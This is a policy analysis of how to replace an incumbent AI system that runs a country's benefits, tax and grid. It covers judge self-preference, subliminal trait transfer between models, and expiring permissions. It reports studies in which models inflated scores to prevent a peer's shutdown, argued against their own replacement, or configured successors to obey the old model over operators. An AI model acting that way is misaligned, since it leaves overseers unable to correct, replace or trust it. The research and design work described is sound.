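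New Zealand also had advantages. It has about five million people, a single national tax authority and a parliament that can change tax law quickly. The programme had steady funding and support through a change of government in 2017, while the IRS repeatedly moved its people to other work. A tax authority can also suspend its services for a while, and Inland Revenue closed most of its own for about a week around Easter 2019 to move income tax to the new system. The imagined country could do the same with the tax work of CAS and, with payments arranged in advance, perhaps with benefits. It could not shut down the grid for a week, so engineers would have to hand over grid control region by region while the power stayed on.

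## The incumbent as judge of its successor

FIRST, New Zealand's old tax system, had no influence on what replaced it because it could only process tax. CAS can also write reports and grade other systems' work, and after eight years the ministry may have no staff who can assess a replacement as quickly. Unlike a president who picks a loyal heir, CAS could bias the choice of its successor without any intent, by doing what officials ask.

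### Four ways to influence the choice

The ministry might ask CAS whether to extend its term. CAS has eight years of payment records, so it can estimate how many payments would go wrong in a cutover. It has no records of faults that nobody noticed, and such faults are one of the main reasons for the term limit. An honest report from CAS would therefore include a detailed estimate of the harm from replacing it and very little about the harm from keeping it.

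Officials might also ask CAS to grade the candidates, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of trial decisions and CAS can do it overnight. But if CAS misreads a benefit rule, it will mark a candidate wrong for reading the rule correctly.

If CAS writes the test, its blind spots carry over into the questions. Suppose it has always underpaid seasonal workers with two employers because it treats them as ordinary cases. It would have no reason to put many of them in the test, so a candidate that pays them properly would score barely higher for doing so.

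Finally, the ministry could do without a judge and count how often each candidate matches past CAS decisions. This rewards resemblance to CAS over quality, even though it looks objective. If each claim needs a yes or a no, and CAS got 95% of them right, a candidate that decided every claim correctly would score only 95%, lower than an exact copy of CAS.

| Candidate | Correct decisions | Matches with CAS |
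|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of CAS | 95% | 100% |
| Copy of CAS with as many new errors again | 90% | 95% |
| Flawless system | 100% | 95% |
| Good rival whose errors are unrelated to those of CAS | 98% | 93.2% |

The good rival matches CAS when both are right (0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%) and when both are wrong (0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%). It comes last, behind a copy that makes five times as many mistakes and a system that makes none, which tie with each other. A newer model trained on CAS decisions would also do well on this test, whether or not those decisions were right.

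Past decisions are more useful for finding cases that people should check. The good rival and CAS would disagree on about 68 of 1,000 claims, with the rival right on 49 and CAS on 19. If officials decided those 68 claims themselves, without knowing which system had given which answer, they would find out which system was better.

### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own output, or that of its model family, when grading. A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Researchers can separate the two explanations by comparing the model's ranking of an answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. If outside judges put the answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it puts it second, the model has favoured it by two places.

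In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used this method on medical advice. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written which. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight favoured themselves, from 0.32 places for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

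Counting how often each model ranked its own answers above others would have been a misleading measure of bias, because it ignores how good the answers were. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them best, and it put them only 0.97 places higher than those judges did. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above just 30.2% of competing ones, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the other judges ranked them.

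Hiding the authors' names, the obvious safeguard, did not prevent this bias. When the researchers revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. It was about the same size when judges had no marking criteria, and roughly half the size in simulated consultations with patients. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it is unclear whose rankings were closer to a doctor's.

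*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges favour answers from models in their own family. Judges from four families of open models made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, none of which they had written. A family's answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges, with a range of 3.4 to 8.4 across families.

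The same data show that answer quality can easily distort the measured bias. The Qwen judge's bias seems to be 16 points when its treatment of Qwen's answers is compared with its treatment of other models' answers. But Qwen's answers were the strongest, and holding the answers fixed reduces the bias to 7.6 points. The Yi judge's bias was also 7.6 points with the answers held fixed, but it seems unbiased on the cruder measure because Yi's answers were the weakest.

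Familiar wording may explain much of this bias. Language models work by predicting text, and text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This suggests that a successor from another company could also gain marks by writing like CAS, though it doesn't prove that familiarity caused the bias.

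*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, then graded their own and one another's choices. Seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average marks. The difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar marks.

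The researchers then told each judge, sometimes falsely, that a set of ingredients was its own selection or another language model's. Sets labelled "your own selection" scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made them. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall marks by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered marks for feasibility.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges rated answers from their own model family no differently than other judges did. The comparison was part of a study of whether AI judges that agree with each other also agree with people. Three models answered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and two of them also served as judges. The largest gap between same-family judges and the others was 0.035 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

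### Why the results differ

A ranking can reveal preferences that marks hide. A judge can give eight similar answers the same mark, but if it has to rank them, it must put some above others. Marks also depend on how strict the judge is. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers 0.75 points lower out of five than outside judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

The material also matters, because medical answers have a style that a model may favour and a list of story ingredients does not. That would explain why the bias appeared in the medical study and disappeared in the blind part of the story study. It doesn't explain the result of Mukherjee and colleagues, whose health answers were also written text. But their check covered only two families, and the judges agreed so little with one another that a small preference might have been hard to detect.

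Hard questions can also make self-preference look bigger than it is. Chae and colleagues cite work by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in telling good answers from bad ones.

The results on labels also seem to conflict. Naming the models slightly reduced the bias in one study, while the words "your own" created a bias in another. This may be because a model doesn't treat its product name as referring to itself. The ministry should hide both kinds of label, but it shouldn't expect this to make CAS neutral.

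CAS would probably show some self-preference when grading letters and written explanations, though nobody can predict how much from these studies. The evidence for self-preference is weaker when the output is a bare decision, such as an amount of money. The bigger danger with those decisions is that CAS will repeat its own mistakes when it decides what the right answer is.

### How a small bias changes the winner

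Suppose competent people would prefer a challenger's work to CAS's in 54% of comparisons. The ministry uses a judge that leans towards CAS by six points, slightly less than the average family bias Awuni and colleagues measured. The challenger then wins only 48% of the comparisons and loses the contest.

A bigger trial makes this worse, because the ministry would become more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 comparisons, the challenger would still win a majority by luck about 31% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, that chance falls to about 10%, and with 10,000 it is almost zero.

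If people judged 1,000 comparisons, they would choose the challenger more than 99% of the time. A ministry that still has staff who understand benefits could manage that many, but a ministry without them might turn to a panel of AI judges instead.

A mixed panel dilutes the bias. Suppose nine judges have equal votes and the ministry adds up their votes across the trial. Each judge with the six-point bias lowers the challenger's share by two-thirds of a point. With three such judges the challenger gets 52% and wins, with six it ties, and with nine it is back at 48%. If every available judge shares the bias, enlarging the panel does not reduce it.

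Judges from different companies can be less independent than they look. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth if the average correlation between their errors is φ (phi):

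independent votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

On the main set of questions, the correlation φ between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

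Kohli measured shared mistakes rather than a shared preference for an incumbent, but models trained on similar text could easily prefer similar answers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that panels helped most where answers could be checked. On one such criterion, two AI judges together came as close to human ratings as another person would. On two criteria that the paper treats as subjective, the gains from adding judges shrank quickly, which suggests that even an unlimited panel would not get that close.

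The choice of members matters more than their number. In Awuni and colleagues' data, a panel with one judge related to one of the candidates reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Answer order was an even bigger problem, with a judge picking a different winner in 55.4% of pairs after the researchers swapped the order. The ministry should keep models related to CAS or to any candidate off the panel where it can, and show every pair in both orders.

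### When a low score means shutdown

A judge may also give false marks to protect the system it is grading. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., ICML 2026) tested eight models. In part of the study, a model had to evaluate another model's work, which deserved a score low enough to get the other model shut down. Judges sometimes inflated the score enough to prevent the shutdown, although nobody had asked them to protect the other model.

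*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the scenarios took place at a fictional AI company and that the researchers don't know why the models behaved this way. The models may have been playing a role, or applying what they had learned about avoiding harm too broadly.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. It also found that models protected a human employee facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown, so loyalty among AIs is probably not the explanation. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang put four models in a similar position and found that responses differed by model, ranging from overriding the shutdown to refusing the task to complying fully.

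For the ministry, the nearest equivalent is an audit of CAS by another AI system. If the auditor can tell from the files that a bad mark would end CAS's term, it may mark too generously. Officials can leave that information out of the files and have people grade some of the same work. A fixed end date also removes much of the problem, because CAS will be replaced regardless of its marks.

### Trials on fresh cases

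For some decisions, the ministry can wait and see which system was right. In a side-by-side trial, CAS keeps making the real decisions while the challenger receives the same new cases, and officials record what the challenger would have done. Later they compare both systems' answers with what happened. If the task is to forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, they need to wait only a day.

*Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (Dutta, 2026) tested a rule of this kind by replaying 48 weeks of cryptocurrency prices. At regular intervals, a retrained forecasting model ran beside the incumbent for a week and replaced it only if its forecasts were better by at least a small margin. The incumbent kept learning during the trial, so the challenger had to beat an up-to-date model. Of 528 challengers, 114 passed. The rule produced better forecasts than replacing the incumbent after every trial or never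 replacing it, but both gains were below 0.1% on the study's measure of error.

Under this rule the incumbent stays unless a challenger beats it, and it stayed almost four times out of five. The rule makes sense for routine retraining, but it would defeat a term limit, because every tie or inconclusive trial would extend CAS's term. The ministry should use the trial to choose between possible successors and to check that the winner is good enough to take over. CAS's results can help set that standard.

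After the ministry picks a winner, it also has to test that candidate on new claims. Suppose ten candidates each have a 90% chance of getting any claim right, and the ministry tests them on 400 claims. The top scorer will get about 92% on average, just by luck. If officials then test that candidate on new claims, its expected score falls back to 90%.

In *Selection Is Not Learning*, Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models that train themselves in rounds. They froze each updated model, compared it with the current one on new questions, and kept it only if it did better. With this check, the share of accepted updates that were harmful fell from 47–77% to 13–16% across three training systems.

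Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, adds that a better trial score supports a choice of successor only with an allowance for differences between the trial and real use. For the grid, that allowance would have to be large if the trial did not include winter.

### Where outcomes are slow or disputed

Even on the grid, events don't fully show how well the challenger would perform. Power stations follow only the instructions from CAS, so nobody sees whether the challenger's instructions would have kept the lights on. Engineers can simulate them, but the result then depends on the simulation, and it would be unwise to use one built by the maker of CAS. A failure that happens once in ten years also has only about a 10% chance of occurring during a one-year trial.

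Tax outcomes arrive slowly. If an audit takes two years to establish what someone owed, a one-year trial has to start at least three years before the end date. Audits also cover only some returns. If CAS chooses which returns to audit, the tax authority may never learn whether those that only the challenger flagged contained errors. It would also have to audit some of the challenger's choices and a random sample.

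Many benefit decisions are never proved right or wrong. If CAS refuses a claim because it decides the claimant is well enough to work, the claimant may take a job out of desperation or give up without appealing, and neither shows whether the decision was correct. Appeal rulings provide some evidence, but they take months and cover only the people who appealed. Experienced officials may also disagree about the same claim.

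The ministry can't avoid human judgement here. It can ask several people, including some from outside the ministry, to decide a random sample of claims without seeing what either system decided. It should measure how often these people agree with one another. If any two of them agree on only 85% of claims, a candidate that agrees with them on 85% does as well as another person would. Requiring 95% would probably rule out every candidate.

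## The incumbent as builder of its successor

Even if officials avoid the bias that CAS would bring to grading the candidates, CAS may have helped build the newer model that its maker offers as a replacement, because developers now use their current models to make the next ones. A model that writes its successor's training data could have a more lasting influence than most presidents have had over the heirs they chose, even if nobody intends it.

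### How much of the work AI does

A model can write examples for its successor to learn from, rank possible answers so that training rewards the better ones, write the training code, and run experiments. Anthropic uses Claude for all of this. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document describing the character it wants its models to have. It explained that Claude uses the document to write practice conversations and rank responses, which can help train future versions. Several Claude models contributed to the document, as *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges, though people wrote most of it.

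According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs. In one research project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000, but the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

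People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules for that project. Anthropic says people are still better at deciding which problems matter and which results to trust, so Claude does not yet design its own successor. But some of the evidence about Claude's progress comes from Claude. For instance, a Claude judge decides whether a coding session succeeded.

The next model learns directly from the examples and rankings, whereas code mostly affects how quickly and reliably training runs. The share of examples and rankings that Claude produces therefore matters more for inheritance than the 80% figure, but *When AI builds itself* doesn't give that share.

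### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The simplest kind of inheritance is open copying. If CAS underpays seasonal workers with two employers, and the maker trains a new model on CAS's decisions, the new model will learn to underpay them too. Someone who checked those decisions against the law could find the fault.

"Subliminal learning" is harder to catch because the training data contain nothing that looks wrong. Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

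1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train a "student" on the remaining answers. The student is a copy of the same original model, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often becomes more likely to say cats, although it has trained only on numbers. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning, and used it to pass on misaligned behaviour as well as animal preferences.

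The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. A student with the same starting weights can learn to imitate those numbers by changing internally much as the teacher did, which also makes it fonder of cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction of change inside the model. A student with different starting weights might match the numbers by changing differently. In Cloud and colleagues' number experiments, the trait passed only between models that shared a base model or behaved very similarly.

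Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, the student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The share fell to 12.9% when they removed the standard opening instructions that the student had seen in training. The effect disappeared when they retrained all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and takes less computing power.

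Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find it after full retraining, and between models with different starting weights, training data, size and design. But with number lists it was far weaker between different models. They compared each student with control students, which had learned from a teacher with no special preference:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
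|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing a model no longer gave a consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, which developers increasingly use, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A developer has these probabilities for its own models but usually not for a rival's, so the method mainly increases the risk of inheritance within one company. Tang and colleagues mostly used very small models and tested only harmless preferences, such as for animals.

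Filtering training data by subject doesn't reliably stop a teacher model from passing its preferences to a student model. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models learned from a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the student's preference for them rose by 19 percentage points if the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18 points if the text contradicted the teacher's preference.

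A trait can also last for several generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three teachers to prefer owls and followed each through ten generations. Every generation was a fresh copy of the same original model, trained on number lists that the previous generation had produced. The teachers mentioned owls in all their answers, the first generation in 55.6%, and the tenth in 21.1%. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable data, so the trait might fade faster in a typical chain.

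The tenth generation never mentioned owls when the researchers removed its usual opening instructions, but its internal activity still showed a trace of the preference. A ministry that tested a successor in unusual conditions could therefore miss an inherited trait that appears in daily work.

### What models choose for their successors

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) studied what a model might do if it could decide how its successor turned out. From each of five open models, they made separate versions that identified with the model's weights, the process currently running, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 questions and answers about what the word "I" refers to, none of which expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgement.

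They then told each version that it had built a more capable successor at its operator's request and would soon be retired, with a backup kept. The version had to choose whether the successor would see itself as the old model's continuation, put instructions from the old model and its backup above the operator's, or follow the operator. In a separate test, the version could change the successor's training data, which was split equally among six groups of examples, each with a different account of what "I" means. It could raise one group's share to half of the total.

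| What "I" refers to | Continuation | Obeys old model first | Follows operator | Raised the group matching its own view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4% | 0% | 96% | n/a |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| Model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

Hao and Ho attribute the pattern to whether the successor could count as the same self. A newly trained model can belong to the same family or share a goal, but it can't have the same weights or be the same running process. For a term limit, the second column is more worrying than the first, because a successor that obeyed the old model would leave a retired incumbent in charge.

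The training-data result is harder to interpret. Even versions that identified with a running process usually raised their own group, although no successor could continue that process. They may have favoured the account their training presented as true.

Hao and Ho asked models whether their successor should keep what the current model identified with or receive something different. Versions that identified with their model family, goal or preferences chose to keep it in 94% to 98% of answers, which Hao and Ho interpret as a wish to continue themselves. But unmodified models also passed on their current preferences 98% of the time. When they configured the successor of an unrelated system, they kept that system's preferences in 88% to 100% of answers. Much of the models' preference for continuity could therefore be a general habit of leaving things as they are.

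Hao and Ho's results bear directly on the choice between a newer model from the same maker and a rival's system. They asked models to approve their own shutdown and hand their work either to an identical copy or to an unrelated model with a different goal and preferences. Unmodified models approved the copy 47% of the time and the unrelated model 58%. Versions that identified with their preferences approved the copy 84% of the time and the unrelated model 13%. A newer model from the same family would fall somewhere between the copy and the unrelated model.

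The models made forced choices in imagined scenarios and didn't build anything. Hao and Ho used one random seed and a small add-on for training, so the effects might not survive further training. They write that models made the successor their continuation "against the operator's instruction", but the scenario gave no such instruction and left the decision to the model. The unmodified models nearly always chose the operator. The study is therefore better evidence that a developer could accidentally create this tendency by how it describes a model to itself than that current commercial models have it.

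The maker of CAS could prevent these scenarios by having its staff make the choices instead. That would be harder for the thousands of smaller decisions about which examples to keep if AI agents prepare the data faster than people can review it.

### Asking a model before it retires

A developer can also ask an outgoing model what it wants for its successors. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences about how it develops and uses future models, but it did not promise to act on them. It also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

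Anthropic tried the process on Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses about its retirement were broadly neutral. They included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who would miss a particular model, and Anthropic acted on both.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* quotes the model's hope that its "spark" would "endure in some form to light the way for future models". Opus 3 also asked for somewhere to share its thoughts, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review its essays before posting them. The model remains available after retirement, to paying users and to developers who request access. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, because each one costs money to run.

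Anthropic justifies the interviews partly on safety grounds. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, especially by a model that didn't share its values, and it sometimes misbehaved when it had no other way to object. An interview gives a model a harmless way to object. It also takes little effort and leaves a record that people can read, unlike a preference hidden in training data.

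It is unclear how much a model's answers in retirement interviews mean. Anthropic says they can depend on context and on whether the model trusts the company. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them. If that also happens in retirement interviews, the company may partly be hearing its own views repeated, and acting on the answers would carry those views into the next model.

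Starlight (2026) criticises Anthropic from the other side in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, arguing that many older Claude models strongly object to retirement, and that overriding their objections is disrespectful and could harm the alignment of future models. Newer models object much less, which Starlight suspects reflects unhealthy adaptation. The change could equally mean that Anthropic has succeeded in training models to accept replacement, and interviews alone can't show which explanation is right.

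An interview with CAS might reveal useful details about the work, but any recorded wish about its successor would need careful handling, because officials who already want an extension could quote CAS's objections to a rival. Publishing the interview would let others challenge those objections, although future models might then train on it.

### What a term limit achieves if traits pass on

Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, like OpenAI's retirement list, recommends a replacement for each outgoing model. The automation company Make told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* to move from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. If parliament lets the maker of CAS choose the successor, it will probably come from the same model family.

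An inherited fault is particularly hard to notice during the handover. Suppose CAS gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. A newer model from the same family corrects 10 of these errors, repeats the other 40 in the same way and makes no new ones. If officials review only the claims on which the two systems disagree, they will see those 10. The newer model will be right every time and look excellent, while the 40 shared errors stay hidden. Comparing CAS with the rival in the earlier example, whose mistakes were unrelated to CAS's, would reveal 49 of the 50 errors.

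Replacement can still be worthwhile when the new model inherits traits from the old one. Some of those traits are worth keeping, such as caution when a claimant's records conflict. The new model may start from new weights and learn from large amounts of other data, which should weaken any hidden transfer. If the maker released a new model every year and a fault faded as slowly as the preference for owls, about a fifth of it would remain after ten years. Nobody has measured whether a harmful fault in a large commercial model would fade faster.

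### Making the successor more independent

The ministry could try to limit inheritance in several ways, each of which leaves a gap:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What can still pass on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model family from the same maker | Hidden transfer that relies on shared weights | Faults from shared data and methods | Training a new model from scratch |
| Traceable training data | Unnoticed use of CAS's decisions and rankings | Traits from sources nobody recorded or tested | Keeping records and replacing rejected data |
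| Independent developer | Faults particular to the maker, and its power over the state | Faults from common sources or copied outputs | Switching supplier |

Building the successor from a separate model family is of limited use if CAS still writes the training data, because the new model could learn the mistake about seasonal workers from CAS's examples.

A more direct approach is for the maker to record which model wrote or ranked each example, so that an auditor can find everything that came from CAS. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracing the origin of data and testing the model that wrote them, because inspecting the content isn't enough. But auditors can't test for a fault that nobody has thought of, and even complete records show only where a trait might have come from.

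Replacing the data could be expensive. If officials needed half an hour per claim, it would take about 30 people working for a year to decide 100,000 old claims again, and about 900 to redo all 3 million claims from a single year. Officials could instead decide only the claims on which an independent system disagrees with CAS, plus a random sample, as in the trials.

An independent developer offers the widest protection, but a separate company isn't necessarily independent. Developers sometimes train models on a competitor's outputs without permission, and Anthropic says it has reduced such copying of its own models by more than 90%. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that hidden traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a wide range of subjects. The ministry should therefore ask a rival developer whether it trained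 on outputs from CAS or other models in the CAS family, and require records as evidence.

For benefits, the country could avoid the problem by returning to a calculator that follows published rules. If programmers wrote it from the law rather than from past decisions, it would inherit nothing from CAS. But officials would have to decide the claims that the rules don't settle.

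## Arrangements that keep replacement possible

If nobody ends CAS's term and CAS is still deciding claims in January, even a successor that inherits nothing from it is no use. The country's ability to replace CAS on 31 December depends mostly on steps people took years earlier, such as giving a rival enough work to stay in business and making officials keep up their skills. Parliament could have arranged these steps when it set CAS's term, and it can still arrange them for the successor.

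### Permissions that expire

CAS can order the treasury's bank to pay claimants and set schedules for power stations because it holds credentials that permit it to. If these permissions last until somebody cancels them, CAS keeps its powers when officials do nothing. Parliament could instead make every permission end on a set date unless a named person renews it. CAS's term would then end if officials did nothing, and an official who wanted to extend it would have to sign for the extension.

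A sunset clause ends an AI system's legal authority on a set date. Expiring permissions also end its technical access, so a bank's computer will reject a payment order if the system's credential expired the night before.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a Council of Europe study, suggests a sunset clause, or expiry date, for public-sector AI systems, with an evaluation after about three years. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes one for cities' AI contracts. But *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds that no current AI governance document properly states when its own approval goes out of date, and calls the result "implicit permanent validity". Aviation has stricter rules for software tools. They define which changes require a new approval, and an applicant who says a change doesn't require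 one has to prove it.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, treats an expired authorisation as no authorisation. Its exceptions also expire, which matters because an official who can't extend CAS's term might try to grant it a permanent exception.

CAS also passes permissions to sub-agents. It may assign one to pay January's housing support, and that sub-agent may assign others to check addresses. If their permissions ran until February, CAS would in effect still be paying benefits after its own term. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) prevents this by making the end date part of the permission. A sub-agent's permission may end before its parent's but never after it, and nobody can grant an open-ended one. The software checks the whole chain before each action, and a sub-agent can do only what every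 agent above it may still do. When CAS's permission ends at midnight, all the permissions below it end too.

*AgentCap* (2026) also limits how often agents can use a permission and how far they can pass it on. At every step down the chain:

- the end date can stay the same or move earlier
- the number of permitted uses can stay the same or fall
- the number of further steps must fall

*AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents, enforces similar rules with cryptography. If an agent writes in a later end date before passing a permission on, the permission fails verification, so the ministry doesn't have to trust CAS to obey the rule. The protocol allows three delegation steps by default and recommends permissions that last less than an hour, which avoids the need to track down and cancel old ones. Such protection is not yet standard. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that common delegation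 systems can record which agent passed authority to which, but don't automatically reduce that authority at each step. The ministry would have to ask for this protection in the contract.

Hourly permissions would need 8,760 renewals a year, so software has to issue them. People should decide only the final date. Parliament could give an office outside the ministry a master permission that ends on 31 December, and a renewal service could issue hourly permissions to CAS under it until then. The office could also publish the status of the master permission, so that a power company could check for itself whether CAS still had authority. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes public logs of this kind, so that regulators, insurers and operators all see the same status.

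The drawbacks are mostly practical. If the renewal service breaks down for an hour, CAS stops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission can also expire halfway through a task, and that people who face too many approval requests grow tired and grant blanket approvals.

A bigger problem is that officials will always renew a permission if letting it lapse would be disastrous. A minister who must renew it on 31 December or allow a blackout will renew it, and will probably do so again the next year, just as the US energy department renewed its 90-day orders for old power plants.

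Parliament can make a lapse less disruptive by ending the permissions in stages. CAS might lose the right to take new benefit claims on 1 October, to change existing awards on 31 December, and to read old files for appeals on 31 March. If the successor struggled with new claims in October, officials would find out while everyone with an existing award was still getting paid. Staging would not help much on the grid, where something has to take over from CAS at once.

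### A standby system

A standby system is an alternative that people keep ready to take over. It can share the live work, for example by deciding 30% of benefit claims while CAS decides the rest. Or it can run on the same cases as CAS without anyone acting on its answers. Sharing live work is the better preparation, because the standby's payments have to reach real bank accounts and its staff have to answer real complaints. Sharing the work also gives a rival supplier the income it needs between contracts to be able to bid at the end of the term.

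Large banks often lack a ready alternative to their outside suppliers. The European Central Bank's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) reports that 82% of the critical functions that the large banks under its supervision had outsourced to outside firms by the end of 2023 were difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of those, 95% were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house, so about 78% of the functions had no easy alternative of either kind. The banks reported these figures themselves, and "difficult" covers a wide range, so they could probably have moved many of these functions despite the difficulty.

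A standby can stop an impatient official from deferring replacement. In the earlier deferral model, replacing CAS cost 10 billion, the cost grew by 10% a year, and the official kept putting it off. Suppose spending on a standby holds the cost flat at 1.5 billion. Waiting a year then seems to cost the official 0.7 × (1 + 1.5)/1.05, or 1.67 billion, which is more than 1.5 billion, so the official replaces CAS on time. The margin is fairly thin, because even with a flat cost, the official starts to defer once replacement costs more than 2 billion.

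The standby saves 8.5 billion at the cutover, so over an eight-year term it pays for itself if it costs less than about 1.06 billion a year, ignoring interest. That limit is about 40% of what running the services cost in the earlier pricing example, which was 20 billion per term, or 2.5 billion a year. A standby that does some of the live work should cost less than an idle one, because CAS then has less to do.

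The impatience that delays a replacement also puts the budget for a standby system at risk. A standby that runs in parallel without deciding any claims is the easiest to cut, because no claimant would notice. If it decides 30% of claims, somebody has to take over those claims before it can be cut.

A standby may also fail in the same way as CAS. Suppose each system gets 5% of claims wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.25% of claims, or 7,500 of the 3 million a year. But Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine AI models on one set of questions. With that correlation, both systems would be wrong on

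0.05² + 0.391 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.1%

of claims, or about 63,000 a year. The standby would repeat roughly 42% of the errors that CAS makes. Kohli's questions were about language and not benefits, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Shared outages are a separate danger. Two systems from different companies may run in the same data centre or rely on the same underlying model, and an export order from one government could stop both. The Pentagon's plan to use several models protects it better against a dispute with one supplier than against a fault common to all the models. For benefits, the country could keep the old rule-based calculator up to date as a further fallback. It would handle unusual claims badly, but its faults would be largely unrelated to those of a language model. The equivalent for the grid is a trained crew with extra power stations in reserve.

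### Exit plans

Financial regulators already make firms plan how to leave important suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), available on EUR-Lex, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Before signing a contract for a critical service, a firm must consider whether it could easily replace the supplier. It must also plan how to leave without disrupting its business, breaking its legal duties or giving customers worse service. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data. The contract must let the firm recover its data in an accessible format if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends. These requirements add to the Data Act's limits on how a cloud provider can obstruct a departing customer.

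The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers in Britain, has similar rules. It distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as one after a supplier collapses. The end of a term is a planned exit, but a foreign order to shut CAS down in one evening would require a stressed one, so the ministry needs both plans. The PRA wants firms to start planning before they sign, when they can still look for alternative suppliers and estimate what leaving would cost. The plan should also specify who may decide to activate it and what would count as success.

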